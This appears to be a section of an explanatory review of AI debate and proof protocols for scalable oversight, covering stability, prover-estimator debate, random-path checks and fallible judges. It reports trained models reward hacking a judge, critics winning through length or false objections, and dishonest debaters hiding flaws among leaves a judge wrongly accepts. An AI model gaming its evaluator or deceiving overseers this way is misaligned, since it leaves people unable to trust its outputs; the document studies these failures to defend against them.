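None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which would reward them for finding the judge's systematic errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which wasn't trained during the experiment. It could read the full solutions but not the private reasoning of the model being trained.

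When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while the accuracy of its answers fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy did not fall after its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
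|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain at the peak. Without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and would risk training past it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, which averages out random errors, but the model still exploited the judge when there was no critic. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, though another round of debate could make up for this.

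The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, critiques became much longer and won on almost all problems, because the judge favored longer text. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Kenton and colleagues report a less reassuring result from a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues. Debate training improved the solutions, but the critic increasingly won with false objections. The problems were easier, and the model could mostly solve them before training, so the critic had fewer real mistakes to find. The leaves of a good decomposition are also supposed to be easy, so a critic rewarded only for winning would have the same incentive to invent flaws in them.

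## Protocols built to tolerate some wrong judgements

A dishonest debater can easily attack an argument that fails as soon as one leaf fails. Several recent protocols therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on a few of the subclaims being exactly right.

### Sixty-six papers or fifty

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses an example to show why the size of a majority matters. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the debaters and the judge agree to accept her claim if most of the 99 published papers on the question are sound and support it. The aggregator is then a majority vote over 99 subclaims.

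Alice says that 66 papers support her. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers really do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be bad. Her opponent Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, and the chance that it is bad is at least

$$\frac{17}{66} \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

Bob doesn't need any idea which papers are bad. If he picked ten at random, he would find at least one bad paper about 95% of the time.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support her. If even one of them is bad, she loses her majority, and checking one paper at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Bob has to check all 50 to be sure that her claim holds.

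| Papers Alice counts in her favour | Bad papers needed to overturn the majority | Chance that a random check finds one | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column, $\rho$, is one divided by the chance in the column before it. It measures how fragile the argument is, and is called fractional block sensitivity. Under the rule "all must be true", $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims.

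For other aggregators some subclaims may matter more than others, so Bob should check those more often. The general definition gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if changing all of Alice's answers in that set would change the conclusion. Then $\rho$ is the smallest possible total weight such that every sensitive set has a weight of at least 1:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive set } B$$

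With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, that subclaim is false with probability at least $1/\rho$.

Stability has an equivalent definition in terms of errors. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, even if the errors are correlated. With the 66 papers and a 1% error rate, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time. But the bound is multiplied by $\rho$ at each level of a tree. At $\rho = 4$, a 1% error rate at the leaves could make the top claim wrong 64% of the time after three levels, though far less often if the errors are independent.

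### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced an earlier protocol that avoids the problem of hidden flaws by requiring much more from the debaters. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, the argument must be short enough to write out in full, and Bob must be able to predict how the judge would rule on every step.

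A second version lets the judge's answers vary at random. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She predicts that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close to her prediction.

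This version also needs a form of stability. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than $K$ points, where $K$ is a fixed number. For fragile arguments, $K$ grows with the number of steps. The number of judgements required grows with the square of $K$. Even at $K = 1$, the published rule requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though this figure comes from a proof and far fewer might be enough in practice.

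Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge of an ideal debate needs to inspect at most 23 bits of the transcript for any calculation that a circuit of a million logic gates can do. Because the judge inspects so few bits, a mistake about one of them can easily decide the debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can locate the false step. Prover-estimator debate is designed for this case. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate goes as follows:

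1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
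5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. At the bottom of the tree, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. The stakes then rise by a factor of $\rho$ at each level.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, which fits his low estimate for the whole claim. The subclaim that Alice picks is probably true, but if it is true, Bob's estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate will be about one point too low, so she gains almost nothing.

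A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. If her argument requires all of its 50 subclaims, Bob can reject it by rating each one only two percentage points too low. If she instead counts 66 of 99 papers as support, then to reject her argument he has to say that 17 of the 66 are bad, which makes his estimates about 26 points too low on average. Alice can expose an error that large further down the debate.

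If Alice has a stable way to split the claim and can answer all of her own subclaims, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average by answering honestly, where $d$ is the depth of the tree. If she sometimes answers falsely, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Developers could therefore use her average reward to tell whether training had worked. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side on a particular question.

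Bob can win on average against false claims whether or not they come with stable arguments, so stability affects only how useful the protocol is. His strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his computation grows by a factor of about eight with each additional subclaim, which gives a factor of $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, for nine subclaims. For a split into 99 papers, the bound is far too large to be practical.

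The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

An early attempt to train language models with this protocol failed. The researchers traced the failure partly to a mismatch between the game's equilibrium, which the theorem is about, and how models learn.

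### A random path down the tree

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* works for the same kinds of problem but is simpler. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Her answers must imply the conclusion she is defending. Bob then calculates $\rho$ for her argument, and she loses immediately if $\rho$ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight $t_i$, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After $d$ levels the judge answers the leaf they have reached, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

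If her original claim is false, at least one of her answers at the first level must be wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would change her conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive set with a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most $\rho$. Bob's random pick lands on one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning applies at every level, so

$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \ge \left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^d$$

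At $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/64. The number of runs needed to catch it with 95% probability is

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1/64)} \approx 190$$

A tree with 99 subclaims per claim and three levels has 970,299 leaves. Nearly all of them can go unchecked.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which of its subclaims are false.

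The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if asking questions is its only source of information about human judgement. Any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least $0.9\rho^d$ judgements, or 58 in this example. With fewer judgements, some sensitive set of leaves goes nearly unexamined, and the errors in a false claim could lie there. The bound assumes that no two leaves contain the same question. It holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree.

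The bound counts both the judgements that people make and those that Bob predicts himself. If he predicts people well, he could do most of the checking and show the judge only the leaf he thinks is wrong. But a dishonest Bob could then choose a leaf that the judge gets wrong.

### Doing without the opponent

Debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of which argues honestly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes this requirement for computations that are $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that their output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers they use are wrong. For instance, a majority of 66 out of 99 still holds if any 16 of the answers (about 16%) are wrong.

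In the simplest version, the single AI, or prover, works through the whole computation and records every question for the judge together with the answer it expects. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list, so that any later change to the list would be detected. It then proves cryptographically that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, and a person checks the answers.

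If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the chance that none of them is among the checked entries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 14\%$$

Repeating the procedure lowers this chance further. If at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements are wrong, the result is still right. The paper example would need 12 or 13 checks, and a million papers with the same share of support would need no more.

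This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work. In all of them, the verifier must know exactly which computation the prover should carry out. In the October protocol, by contrast, Alice can decide how to split each claim as the debate goes on. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks whose steps people couldn't describe.

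They do have a method that works without robustness and needs only one check, but the answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. This can work for a database, but there is little reason to expect human judgement to follow such a formula. Similar methods would require someone to "read the code" behind a person's judgement, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes as implausible.

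### What happens when the judge is wrong

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal work on debate and single-prover proofs takes human judgements "as defining what is correct". Stability limits the effect of wrong subclaims, but the judge's answer about a leaf is still right by definition. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random variation in judgements, but it treats the typical judgement as the truth.

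To see what a fallible judge would do, take the example with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, and suppose that the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong at random. Alice is honest and all of her answers are correct. In 190 runs, the chance that the judge wrongly rejects at least one leaf is

$$1 - 0.99^{190} \approx 85\%$$

An honest Alice would usually lose if a single rejection were enough to defeat her, so the rule has to count rejections. When Alice is honest, 1% of runs end in rejection, compared with about 2.5% when her claim is false and only just detectable. The table shows how many runs it takes to tell the two cases apart with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

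| Judge's random error rate | Honest Alice faces at least one rejection in 190 runs | Runs needed when the rule counts rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | about 290 |
| 1% | 85% | about 770 |
| 5% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |

At a 1% error rate, Alice would lose with 13 or more rejections in 770 runs. These figures are illustrative and rest on four assumptions: the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, errors are independent, the error rate is known, and a trusted random draw, rather than Bob, chooses the path.

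Voting on each leaf would take fewer judgements, at most 570 in total, because a majority of three independent judgements reduces the 1% error rate to 0.03%. An honest Alice would then have about a 6% chance of being rejected at least once in 190 runs.

Zhang and colleagues study the trade-off directly, in a setting where a person questions a single AI. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

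$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar{q}$. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, and rejects it after a single failed check. This rule accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, however the AI adapts its answers. But each extra check increases the chance of rejecting a true claim.

The severity of that trade-off depends on how strong each check is. With $c = 99\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, a single vote over 99 papers, 66 of them in favour, requires 11 checks. If the AI always gives adequate answers, a true claim passes them all at least 90% of the time. Using three levels raises $q$ to 63/64 and requires 193 checks, so the guarantee for a true claim falls to 14%. Rejecting a claim after one failed check is reasonable only when the checks are strong.

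### Errors that more runs don't remove

Voting can't remove systematic errors. If the judge always rejects 1% of the leaves in an honest argument, counting rejections might still work. At 1/64, or about 1.6%, the honest argument produces as many rejections as the protocol guarantees for a false one. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, this happens at about 0.1%. The judge's systematic error rate therefore limits the depth of the tree, even when the argument is stable at every level.

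A dishonest Alice wants to rest her case on false leaves that the judge accepts. In a three-level argument where each claim has 66 supporting claims, she needs at least 17 false claims out of 66 at every level. That makes $17^3 = 4{,}913$ false leaves among $66^3 = 287{,}496$, or 1.7%. If the judge wrongly accepts all of them, Bob will never catch her, however many runs he gets. Under the rule "all must be true", she would need only one such leaf. Stability therefore makes this kind of deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

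Training may help her find such leaves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Correlated evidence, which worries Bowkis and colleagues, is a problem for these protocols mainly when the judge shares the mistake. If all 66 papers rely on the same faulty method, a judge who recognises the fault will catch it on the first random check, because every paper has it. But a judge who trusts the method will approve all 66, and the large majority will make the argument look very stable.

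Irving proposed letting Bob overwrite a small share of the judge's answers to address such errors, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still lists protection against systematic human errors among the desired improvements.

### Correct arguments that these protocols reject

Requiring stability excludes some correct arguments. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps needs every step, so $\rho$ is 1,000. The October protocol rejects the proof outright if the agreed limit on $\rho$ is lower. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat the proof by making each step look very slightly doubtful. The protocols have to reject such arguments because they can't distinguish a correct argument from a false one with a single hidden flaw.

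Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, so if one argument is unstable, she may be able to find another. For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having the debaters write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The debate would then cover only the claims that need human judgement, such as whether the formal statement captures the original question.

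Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Voting removes only random errors, and it doesn't change how the leaves combine. In the code review from the first section, three independent checks of each database query would make every verdict more reliable, but the change would still be safe only if all eight queries were. The judge can check all eight, but 8,000 queries would require a different kind of evidence, such as a program that verifies that every query passes through the same safe function.

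Some important tasks can neither tolerate a small share of wrong judgements nor be verified by a proof checker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use a long legal contract as their motivating example, and both say that every passage has to be correct. Misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions, and no proof checker can determine how a court would interpret a contract's wording. Doubly-efficient debate could still handle such a contract, but only if the opponent finds the bad passage and the judge gets that passage right.
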